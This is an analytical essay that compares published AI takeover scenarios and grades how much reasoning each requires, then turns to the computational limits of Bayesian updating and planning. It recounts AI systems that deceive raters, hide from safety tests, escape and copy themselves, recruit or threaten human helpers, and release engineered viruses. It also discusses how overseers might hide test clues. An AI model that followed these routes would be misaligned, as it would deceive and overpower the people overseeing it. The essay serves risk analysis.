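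In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a slower takeover. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer, runs many copies of itself, recruits human helpers and eventually releases an engineered virus that makes people more dependent on AI. Most of these steps need skills that capable people already have, applied on a larger scale. Designing the virus would need more than that if it had to work without much testing. They present Sable as an illustration, and think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as we can predict that a strong chess engine will beat an amateur but not which moves it will play.

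### Deception learned in training

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) starts from an ordinary training process. A fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research and rewards it when human raters like the results. The raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear. It learns to look safe in every test while breaking the rules whenever that increases its reward. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work, and research speeds up until the staff can no longer follow it. At some point the copies seize control of the reward process because they can get more reward that way than by pleasing anyone.

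Alex's training material is full of information about machine learning, its developers and their biases, so Alex doesn't have to learn from scarce data. Cotra expects facts such as "I am a machine learning model" to be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall, and says that no "brilliant insight" is involved. She compares Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Alex does have to plan well over long periods, but Magma trains it to do that because long-range planning is useful in research.

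Concealment is the hardest part, since Alex has to pass every safety test that Magma can devise. But if Alex tries to seize power too early and fails, Magma penalizes the attempt and continues training, which teaches Alex to be more patient. Alex gets a second chance, which Bostrom's AI might not, only because Cotra assumes that Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions. If Magma stopped for good after one serious attempt, Alex would have to fool it the first time. Cotra states these assumptions openly and says that the story "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass".

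Cotra considers it dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a world-changing scientist but too weak to find a deceptive strategy that reliably earns more reward. In her view, training may well be imperfect, but the same training that makes Alex useful would probably also make it deceptive. This argument is convincing for lies to raters, which Alex can practise many times. It is less convincing for the final seizure of power, because Alex can't rehearse a real takeover and learn from the result.

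Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out conditions instead of telling a story. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world represent "with reasonable accuracy" what they would gain from power over people. Reasonable accuracy is a much lower standard than near-ideal belief updating. Carlsmith leaves open how the systems would gain power and how many would be involved, but he asks how easily they could get what they need, given that a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

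### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky accepts that superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that even "merely human-level" systems could defeat humanity. His argument is mostly arithmetic. He assumes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ computing operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computation used in training could then pay for

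$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of running time, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the AI copies need at least one safe base, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might get people to rent property for them by paying or threatening them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still work for the company. From there they could build up weapons and hack into other systems. Human criminals or revolutionaries could attempt each of these steps. No single step has to succeed, because the copies can try another route. Karnofsky also expects some AI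 systems to get caught stealing or lying, but he thinks people would go on using AI anyway.

The main requirement is coordination, which Karnofsky simply assumes. He asks the reader to imagine that, "for some weird reason", the systems all work together against humanity, and adds in a footnote that they could do it by email. Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan in a given year, there would be about 300 exposures that year. But copies of one model don't act independently. They may all keep the secret for the same reason, or all reveal it in response to the same question, so multiplying individual risks could make exposure seem more or less likely than it is. Each copy needs only human ability, although the population as a whole would have to out-reason and outproduce its opponents.

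### A race between companies

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, combines large numbers of AI systems, speed and superintelligence. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. Agent-1 at first makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI help, and Agent-2 triples the pace. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at implementing experiments, but it is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists at deciding which experiments to run. During 2027, the systems come to surpass all humans at all tasks.

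The early steps in "AI 2027" are within human ability. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could plan and carry out an escape, copy itself to hacked servers and avoid detection, though how well it would do over the following weeks is "unknown and in doubt". The later steps need much more ability. In the "race" ending, a misaligned successor wins the government's trust, gains control of a fast-growing robot economy and eventually kills humanity with biological weapons that spread unnoticed.

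In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so AI 2027 clearly doesn't assume that an AI this capable would be impossible to catch. Whether Agent-4 wins depends on what people do when they become suspicious, which makes the scenario a contest with human opponents.

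The weapon is the part that most resembles Yudkowsky's strike. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts it would work as described in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate alerts to infected people by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would leave measles barely able to spread. He adds that widespread real-time sequencing of viruses would make it very hard for a weapon to reach the whole world without setting off alarms. This is a strong objection if humanity builds such defences and keeps control of them. In the race ending, though, AI systems have been running much of the world for some time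 before they use the weapon, so humanity may already have lost that control.

The authors have since revised some of this. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, had put superintelligence in early 2028. A later date gives people more time to prepare but doesn't affect how well the AI has to reason. The change to the plot in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* matters more, because OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. A misaligned AI in that world has to deal with people and also beat other powerful AIs or reach some agreement with them.

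### Losing control without a plan

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure that no mastermind plans. In the first half, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning widens this gap. Police forces find ways to reduce complaints without reducing crime, and companies increase profits by manipulating customers. People correct the worst cases for a while, but eventually they need machine learning to do that too. Human reasoning gradually loses to methods "honed by trial-and-error".

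Hardly any of this requires foresight, and the systems have no plan to hide. Trial and error uses plentiful data and short feedback loops, the conditions in which learning systems do best.

The second half of the essay adds systems that do seek influence. They behave well because good behaviour brings them more influence, and developers have trouble telling them apart from systems that just do as they are told. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some automated systems to fail, and these failures cause others. By now people depend on the systems too much to recover, so the influence-seekers have no further reason to cooperate. The same event changes all their incentives at once, so they don't have to plan this moment years ahead or agree on a date. But they still have to out-think the people and programs that try to detect them. Some readers object that the essay's calm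 tone hides the role of force, because AI systems could hardly keep control without commanding the robots and weapons that mattered.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* describes how humans might create this dependence themselves. Suppose two investment firms use equally good AI traders. One firm studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other acts at once, makes far more trades and earns far more money. Such competition pushes people to give AI control of important systems, and switching it off would then cause serious harm. The essay compares this to cutting off electricity. The 2003 blackout in New York lasted 29 hours and led to as many as 90 deaths. The essay still assumes that a superintelligence with harmful goals appears eventually, but by then the system already runs much of the economy, so it doesn't need break-ins, secret bases or recruited helpers.

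Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a scenario in which no AI has to want power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future against its will without anyone having planned it. This scenario requires AI that is better or cheaper than people at most useful work, but it doesn't require secrecy or a long plan. Its weak points are political and economic. For example, voters might notice what was happening and use laws or taxes to keep their influence.

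### The scenarios compared

Each scenario's grade in the table reflects its most demanding essential step. The last column gives the quotation or part of the work that supports the grade.

| Scenario | Scarce data | Planning horizon | Concealment | Coordination among copies | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Some, for new weapons | Long, from early weakness to open attack | Very strict, for one watched system | Not needed | Near-ideal | Chapter 8, on the treacherous turn |
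| *AGI Ruin*, nanotechnology story | Extreme | Possibly short, but intricate | Complete until the attack | Not needed | Near-ideal | The AI waits for "near-certainty of victory" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | High for the virus | Long, in adjustable steps | High | High | Better than human, or near-ideal if the virus must work untested | The story of Sable |
| Carlsmith | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Better than human | "with reasonable accuracy" |
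| Cotra | Low | Long | High, but with retries | High | Better than human | Plans across "about as wide a range of domains as humans can" |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Low | Long, with many alternatives | Partial | Very high | Better than human, as a group | "merely human-level" |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | High for the weapon | Several years | High, and it fails in the other ending | High | Better than human, or near-ideal if the weapon is essential | "eclipsing all humans at all tasks" |
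| *What failure looks like* | Low | Mostly short | Moderate | Little | Better than human | "honed by trial-and-error" |
| MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* | Low for the handover | Short for the handover | Little until late | Not needed | Better than human | "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Low | None | None | None | Better than human, at most work | "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities" |

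No scenario needs an ideal reasoner. The near-ideal grades come from inventing a weapon that works with almost no testing and from keeping a secret when a single slip would be fatal. The grade for secrecy is less certain because it depends on how closely people watch and how they respond to anything odd. If Bostrom's AI had careless overseers who explained away its mistakes, better-than-human reasoning might be enough.

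The first premise of the complexity argument therefore holds for some famous stories but not for most of the others. The table doesn't show whether a better-than-human system would be far enough ahead to win.

### The practical steps the stories skip

Critics object instead that the scenarios leave out the hard practical work. One critic of Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra argues that adding millions of AI researchers might achieve less than expected, because the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without a clear increase in the rate of progress. The critic adds that weapons take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production. An AI that designed a deadly microbe would need laboratory experiments, and probably tests on people, before it could rely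 on the microbe. It would also need human helpers. It's unclear how a program that communicates by text or video would inspire the loyalty that political leaders get through personal presence, and governments could freeze its bank accounts.

These obstacles affect how much computation the AI's reasoning takes, because experiments and reasoning can partly replace each other. An AI that runs many experiments can learn as human scientists do, but it needs laboratories, helpers and time, and more people could notice. If it skips the experiments, it has to draw correct conclusions from much less data, which requires something closer to near-ideal reasoning. A story in which the AI builds a new weapon quickly and secretly has to assume that reasoning can replace almost all of the testing.

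One defender replied that this is possible for at least some technologies. He argued that people who know exactly what they are doing work much faster than beginners, as video game speedrunners do. Many technologies might give an AI a huge advantage, and it needs only one for which intelligence can replace most of the experiments. He guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years. That range does little to settle the dispute, because a day would allow almost no physical testing and five years would allow a large research program. His reply about persuasion was stronger. He said that AI systems learn from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of people.

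Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) suggests that the stories make their AIs so capable because the writers are often trying to persuade skeptics who expect people to respond sensibly. Their AI therefore has to be able to beat a reasonably competent civilization. Kendiukhov doubts that the real one is so competent. In one of his examples, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of a model's reward, and training produced sexually explicit text until the staff woke up and noticed. He imagines AIs only slightly better than humans that develop a dangerous virus slowly, running experiments with the open help of human sympathizers and needing little secrecy, while nobody with the power to stop them acts.

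One commenter on the essay argues that low competence on all sides might produce a different ending. Clumsy AIs could cause a disaster large enough to wreck chip factories and research labs but too small to kill everyone. AI development would then stop, and the AIs would not gain lasting control. Another commenter disputes Kendiukhov's description of *AI 2027*, saying that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the government in that scenario as competent.

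The most common defence of these scenarios is that each illustrates one path among many. *AI 2027* describes itself as "one of many possible futures", and *What failure looks like* says that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he could cut almost any of his points and still be left with some risk. Kaj Sotala makes the same argument in *Some conceptual highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios*. A single detailed scenario is easy to criticize because it must get so many details right, while a list of alternatives needs only one to happen.

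The arithmetic supports this up to a point. A story with ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success has about an 11% chance of working. With ten independent stories like this, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. But takeover stories often share steps. If all ten required the AI to keep the same secret, and it had only a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that any of them worked could not exceed 10%, however many similar stories we added. A long list of alternatives therefore answers the complexity argument only if some of them avoid the near-ideal steps, so more versions of the secret superweapon story would not help. Christiano's essay and Kulveit and colleagues' account do avoid those steps, as does Karnofsky's if one accepts the coordination it assumes.

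## Updating beliefs: what it costs and what data can show

An AI system that designs a weapon without testing it, or hides from people who may already suspect it, has to draw many conclusions from limited evidence. It can fail because the calculation takes too long or because the evidence doesn't contain the answer, in which case more computing power won't help.

### Bayesian networks and treewidth

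Suppose an AI system has to estimate which of 40 employees suspect it of misbehaving. Each of them either does or doesn't, so a table with a probability for every combination has $2^{40}$ entries, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. One piece of evidence, such as an odd question from one employee, could change every entry.

The system needs far fewer numbers if it has information about who influences whom. Suppose suspicion passes along a line of 40 desks, with each employee hearing only from the one before. The system then needs one probability for the first employee and two for each of the others, one for when the previous employee is suspicious and one for when they aren't. That makes 79 numbers.

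This is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The arrows never form a circle. Each variable has a small table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

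Suppose the first employee is suspicious with probability 10%, and the second is suspicious with probability 50% if the first is and 2% otherwise. The second is then suspicious with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8%. The system can now drop the first employee from the calculation and move on to the third. Evidence about someone further along requires similar sums in the other direction, but the whole calculation takes only a few hundred operations.

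If the employees instead sit in five rows of eight, and each hears from the colleague in front and the colleague to the left, forgetting someone is harder because their neighbours' suspicions may be related through them. The system needs a joint table covering the person it forgets and everyone linked to them. If it works through the office one column at a time, each table covers at most six people and so has at most $2^6 = 64$ entries. Forty such tables have at most 2,560 entries in total, so updating takes a few thousand operations.

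The treewidth of a network is the largest number of other variables that any of these tables must cover when the system removes variables in the best possible order. It is 1 for the line of desks and 5 for the rows. If everyone influences everyone else, it is 39, and the system again needs the table with $2^{40}$ entries. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) gives an equivalent definition. It starts by linking all parents that share a child, dropping the directions of the arrows, and adding links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another, when the added links are chosen to keep that group as small as possible.

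Updating a network of $n$ yes-or-no variables with treewidth $w$ requires roughly $n \times 2^{w+1}$ table entries. This number grows in proportion to the size of the network but exponentially with the treewidth. An office of 20 rows of 20 has treewidth 20 and needs about 840 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds. An office of 100 rows of 100 needs $2.5 \times 10^{34}$, which would take a machine that processed $10^{18}$ entries per second about 800 million years.

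### Why approximation doesn't remove the difficulty

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into such a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin, and each clause becomes a variable that is true when the coins satisfy it. A last variable is true when every clause is true. A chain of intermediate variables keeps the probability tables small. The probability that the last variable is true equals the share of all coin settings that satisfy the formula. With 100 coins, this probability is zero if there is no solution and at least $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, if there is one. An algorithm that computed it exactly would therefore solve 3-SAT and also count the solutions.

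Nobody needs 31 decimal places to make a decision, but updating a belief on evidence can take a lot of computation even when a rough answer is enough. Without evidence, a program can flip all the coins 10,000 times and estimate the probability of most events to within about one percentage point. With evidence, the simplest sampling method has to discard every run that doesn't match it. If the evidence had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, the program would need about ten trillion runs to get 10,000 matches.

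Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no cleverer method avoids this in every network unless P = NP. Even computing an estimate guaranteed to be within 0.49 of the true probability is NP-hard, because such estimates could be used to solve 3-SAT. In the 3-SAT network, we assume as evidence that the whole formula is true and estimate the probability that the first coin shows heads. If every solution has heads there, the true probability is 1 and the estimate must be above one half. If every solution has tails there, the estimate must be below one half. If some solutions have heads and others have tails, either choice is safe. We can therefore fix the first coin as heads if the estimate is above one half and as tails otherwise, then do the same for each remaining coin, keeping the earlier ones fixed. After one estimate per coin, we have a solution if there is one.

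Cognitive scientists who describe the mind as Bayesian often responded to such results by saying that the brain only approximates. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), replied that approximation doesn't solve the problem. They used the task of finding the most probable explanation, which in the office example means the most probable complete list of who is suspicious and who isn't. Finding that list is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. For any fixed probability between 0 and 1, finding a list at least that probable is also NP-hard.

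Programmers nevertheless see approximate methods run fast and give good answers. According to the letter, this happens only on a restricted set of inputs, for which the problem was already tractable. Anyone who claims that a mind updates efficiently therefore has to say what restriction makes this possible. Low treewidth is one candidate. Kwisthout (2016) says in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact updating also needs a limit on how many values each variable can take. With ten levels of suspicion instead of two, the largest table for the five rows of desks grows from 64 entries to a million.

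This argument is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would "just approximate" the ideal reasoner. It shows that, unless P = NP, no method can guarantee near-ideal answers to every problem with a reasonable amount of computation. But the letter was about human minds, and people do learn from evidence. Machines can also use whatever regularities in the world make this possible, so the argument doesn't rule out a machine that updates its beliefs better than a human does.

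A system that needs only a few plausible accounts of what its overseers know may not need to calculate probabilities, because it can draw samples from its updated beliefs instead. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that some models probably allow efficient sampling even though nobody can efficiently calculate their probabilities. In the worst case sampling is hard too, because a single sample from the 3-SAT network, given that the formula is true, would solve the 3-SAT problem.

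### Is low treewidth the only way out?

Low treewidth makes updating fast, but some other kind of network structure might do the same. The 2010 theorem was meant to rule this out. It shows that if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can update in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of large treewidth.

AI systems have since refuted the hypothesis, and Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have found a simpler, 18-page proof. The theorem assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer gives any reason to believe that efficient updating requires low treewidth. But refuting the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for networks of high treewidth.

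An older result, from Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha's *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2008), still holds. It shows that in networks of yes-or-no variables with undirected links, the computing time needed to update beliefs grows faster than any fixed power of the treewidth, even on the easiest network of each treewidth. The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP, under which NP-hard problems stay hard even if a different program can be used for each input length. The second was a conjecture about grids inside large networks, which Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved a few years later. The main result did not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, although some sharper versions in the same paper did.

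Both theorems concern algorithms that must work for any probabilities in the tables. Particular probabilities can make even a dense network easy to update. Suppose the employees arrive one after another and each may hear from everyone already there, so that the treewidth is 39. If each newcomer's suspicion depends only on how many of the others are suspicious, not on which ones, the system can keep a running count. The count never takes more than 41 values, and exact updating needs only a few thousand operations. A system that discovers a pattern like this can skip almost all of the work, but the theorems don't establish how often such patterns occur in the world.

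### What computation cannot recover

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the known limits on AI by their cause and separates intractability from two limits on what data can show. The first, which the paper calls indistinguishability, occurs when the process that produces the data turns different situations into the same observations, so no amount of data can tell those situations apart. The second is the problem of induction. Even when different situations produce different observations, a finite amount of data usually fits many hypotheses.

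Bayes' rule makes indistinguishability easy to see when we write it for two competing hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

In the earlier example, an AI system saw a placeholder name and raised its estimate that it was in a test from 20% to 75%, because such names were twelve times as common in tests as in real jobs. If the developers make the test records look exactly like real ones, the middle fraction is 1 for every record. The system's estimate then stays at 20% even after a million records, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation would do no better.

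The same holds for a hidden alarm on a server. If nothing the system can observe is correlated with the alarm, the system can only guess whether the alarm exists, based on what it knows about similar companies. In practice developers leave clues, and a better reasoner will notice more of them. Overseers can limit even a very capable system by withholding such evidence, but they have to remove clues they may not have noticed themselves.

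A learner's starting assumptions matter because of the problem of induction. The "no free lunch" theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average. A method can do better than the others only if the world has structure that suits it. AIXI assumes one such structure by giving shorter programs higher prior probability, so an ideal reasoner's first conclusions depend on its prior probabilities as well as on the evidence.

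### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* contains the best-known claim about how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code, and a human civilization with many people as intelligent as Einstein spends decades studying the message. The message is a series of pictures of about 4.2 million bits each, sent ten years apart from a universe with different physics. By the third picture, the humans have worked out much of that physics. They later trick the senders into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The humans stand for an AI, and the senders for its slow-witted makers.

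Yudkowsky concludes that by the third frame of a falling apple, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity and be seriously considering it, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis". His standard is Solomonoff induction, which is the belief-updating half of AIXI and requires infinite computing power. He doesn't expect a real system to reach that standard, and would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will come close to using its data efficiently.

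The humans in the story also do a huge amount of thinking to reach their conclusions. They get half a billion years while three days pass for the senders, so they think about 60 billion times faster. An AI that had to make up for missing data in this way could need an enormous amount of computation.

In a 2023 reply, the physicist and blogger titotal takes the claim to mean that a few frames would make Newton's theory of gravity very probable and general relativity fairly probable. He accepts that the system would learn a lot from the first frames, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate. After that, each frame adds less, so frame 21 of a falling apple shows little that the first 20 didn't.

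The frames also lack the information needed to identify gravity. Two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, while a light breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. If nothing else disturbed the apples, each would move a little over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass, but both distances are far too small for a webcam to detect.) On video, both apples fall downwards without visibly moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other.

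To explain the fall by attraction, the system would have to assume an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything on the screen. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The evidence is ambiguous because general relativity, the theory the AI is meant to discover, implies that an observer in a small closed room can't tell standing on a planet from accelerating through space.

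Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit, which turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives an older estimate of 38.) During an eclipse, they also measured how much the Sun bends starlight, which is about 1.75 arcseconds. For a falling apple, the two theories' predictions differ by far less than one part in a trillion.

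The number of bits in a picture is therefore a poor guide to how much can be learned from it. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits. Suppose the shortest program that produces the frames from general relativity, including the camera, the planet and the apple, is 1,000 bits longer than one in which things accelerate down the screen. Solomonoff induction then starts with odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1 in favour of the simpler program. The frames contain far more than 1,000 bits, but only the bits that the two programs predict differently can change those odds.

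The light in the picture might be more useful than the apple's fall for working out relativity. Shadows, colours and the bending of light in a drop of water are clues to how light behaves, and physicists reached special relativity through the theory of light. But an ordinary camera blurs or discards most of the fine detail that this inference would need. titotal's test pictures contained none of that detail, because he took the apple and the grass from computer animations whose code did not include relativity.

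Yudkowsky's claim is defensible if it means only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the system considers. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis before the first video frame arrives. But a system can act on a theory only if it can pick that theory out from its rivals, and if Yudkowsky means that the system could do this, titotal has the better argument. titotal concedes that a real AI would be far less restricted than his imaginary one, and today's systems have been trained on physics textbooks.

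For a takeover, the question is therefore which facts are missing from the data an AI already has. The equations of quantum mechanics are well known and in principle determine how a newly designed protein behaves. An AI designing a microscopic factory lacks mainly the computation to work out what those equations imply, and an experiment can supply the answer without that computation. But no equation gives a guard's private doubts, so the AI has to get evidence from the guard or from someone who knows him.

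### Could a system improve its own updating?

A system that updates poorly might rewrite itself until it updates well. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that this would help less than Bostrom supposes. Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence $I$ as the effort put into improving the system, $O$, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, $R$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O(I)}{R(I)}$$

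If the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and $R$ is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that $R$ may also rise, because the system makes the easy improvements first. Suppose $I$ starts at 1 and $O = I$. With $R$ fixed at 10, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after 100 units of time. With $R = 9 + I$, which is also 10 at the start, it reaches only about 64 and then grows by nearly the same amount in each unit of time.

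Benthall then uses Bayes' rule to ask how fast $R$ would rise for prediction. A system can predict better by calculating the update more accurately or faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. Accuracy is limited to that of a perfect update, and speed to what the hardware allows. The prior is by definition what the system believes before it sees any data, so the system can't improve it intelligently. Data has no such limit, but the system has to get it from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't achieve an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code, and that policy should concentrate on access to data.

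The ceilings are real, but the argument doesn't show how close any system is to them. In the office with five rows of desks, switching from the full table to the network method cuts the computation by a factor of about 400 million on the same hardware. Since exact updating is NP-hard, a real system will probably always fall somewhat short of the accuracy ceiling. The fixed prior is also less limiting than it looks, because an AI that designs its successor can build what it has learned into the successor's starting assumptions.

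Benthall's conclusion also depends on how fast $R$ rises. If $R$ grew with the square root of $I$, growth would still speed up, though not exponentially. The argument covers only self-modification, but in most of the takeover stories the AI can also rent or steal computers and read whatever it can reach. Benthall treats both hardware and data as open-ended and says his case is "not a decisive argument". It is most useful against stories in which a sealed-off system becomes superintelligent by thinking about its own code, which Karnofsky's scenario of millions of human-level copies doesn't require.

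### How language models update

Researchers have tested whether existing language models follow Bayes' rule on much smaller problems. One test uses the fact that a Bayesian reasoner can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. In the placeholder example, the system has a 16% chance of seeing a placeholder and raising its estimate to 75%, and an 84% chance of not seeing one and lowering its estimate to about 9.5%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which is where the system started.

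Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They gave models a series of data points, such as the results of coin flips, and let the models continue the series. A Bayesian model's average prediction shouldn't drift as it generates more imaginary data, because it has learned nothing new. In three experiments, they found that the models' predictions drifted and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data the way Bayes' rule requires.

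Ritwik Gupta and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). They showed models flips of a biased coin and compared the predictions with exact Bayesian ones. The models often started with a wrong estimate of the coin's bias, but then updated roughly correctly. The effect of a bad starting estimate shrinks as more flips come in. For example, a reasoner that begins as though it had already seen 8 heads and 2 tails, and then sees 50 heads in 100 flips, puts the chance of heads at 58/110, or about 53%.

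In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Sohaib Imran and colleagues measured how far a piece of evidence moved a model's odds between two hypotheses. They compared this with the shift implied by the probabilities the model itself gave that evidence under each hypothesis. Across five families of models, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. A model that updates consistently can still be wrong, however, if it starts from badly mistaken beliefs.

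In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues studied a task closer to reading a person's intentions. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer and then learned which one the customer preferred. Standard models improved little after the first round and did much worse than a program that applied Bayes' rule to the customer's possible tastes. Models trained to imitate that program, including its early wrong guesses, did better, and the skill carried over to choosing hotels and products. These models had learned a shortcut for belief updating, at least for tasks of this kind.

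All of these tasks have a handful of hypotheses and an exact answer that a short program can compute. An AI agent that can write and run code could get the coin and flight problems right even if it updates badly without help. With hundreds of densely connected unknowns, its program would run into the same exponential growth in computing time as anyone else's, unless the agent found a pattern to exploit.

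## Planning: why long plans under uncertainty are hard to compute

Even an AI system with accurate beliefs would have to plan the many steps of a takeover. Complexity theorists have worked out how hard planning is for a range of problems, from simple ones where the planner sees everything to harder ones where several agents each see something different. Takeover plans look more like the harder problems, but an AI can make its planning easier in several ways.

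### When the planner sees everything

Suppose an AI system has ten decisions to make, with 20 options for each. There are $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{13}$. A program that checked a million sequences per second would need about four months to check them all.

The system can avoid this work if it has a list of all the situations that could arise and always knows which one it is in. It starts with the last decision and finds the best option in every situation. Then it moves back one decision at a time. The value of being in situation $s$ at step $t$ is

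$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \right]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for option $a$, and the sum averages over the situations $s'$ that might follow. The system has already worked out $V_{t+1}$, so it only ever looks one step ahead. With 1,000 situations, the whole calculation takes about 10 × 1,000 × 20 × 1,000 = 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. The method saves so much because all the sequences that reach the same situation have the same best continuation.

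This method is called dynamic programming, and it solves the Markov decision processes in the theorems about power-seeking. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) states that it takes on the order of $K^4$ operations with $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ steps, so this kind of planning is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that it is also among the hardest problems in P, so even a huge number of processors working in parallel probably can't solve it almost instantly.

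We usually describe a situation by facts, such as which servers the system controls and which employees trust it. With 100 yes-or-no facts there are about $10^{30}$ possible situations, far too many for any method that has to list them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied planning problems described by such facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, the facts that the action changes. Renting a server, for example, might require money and an account, and leave the agent with a server but no money.

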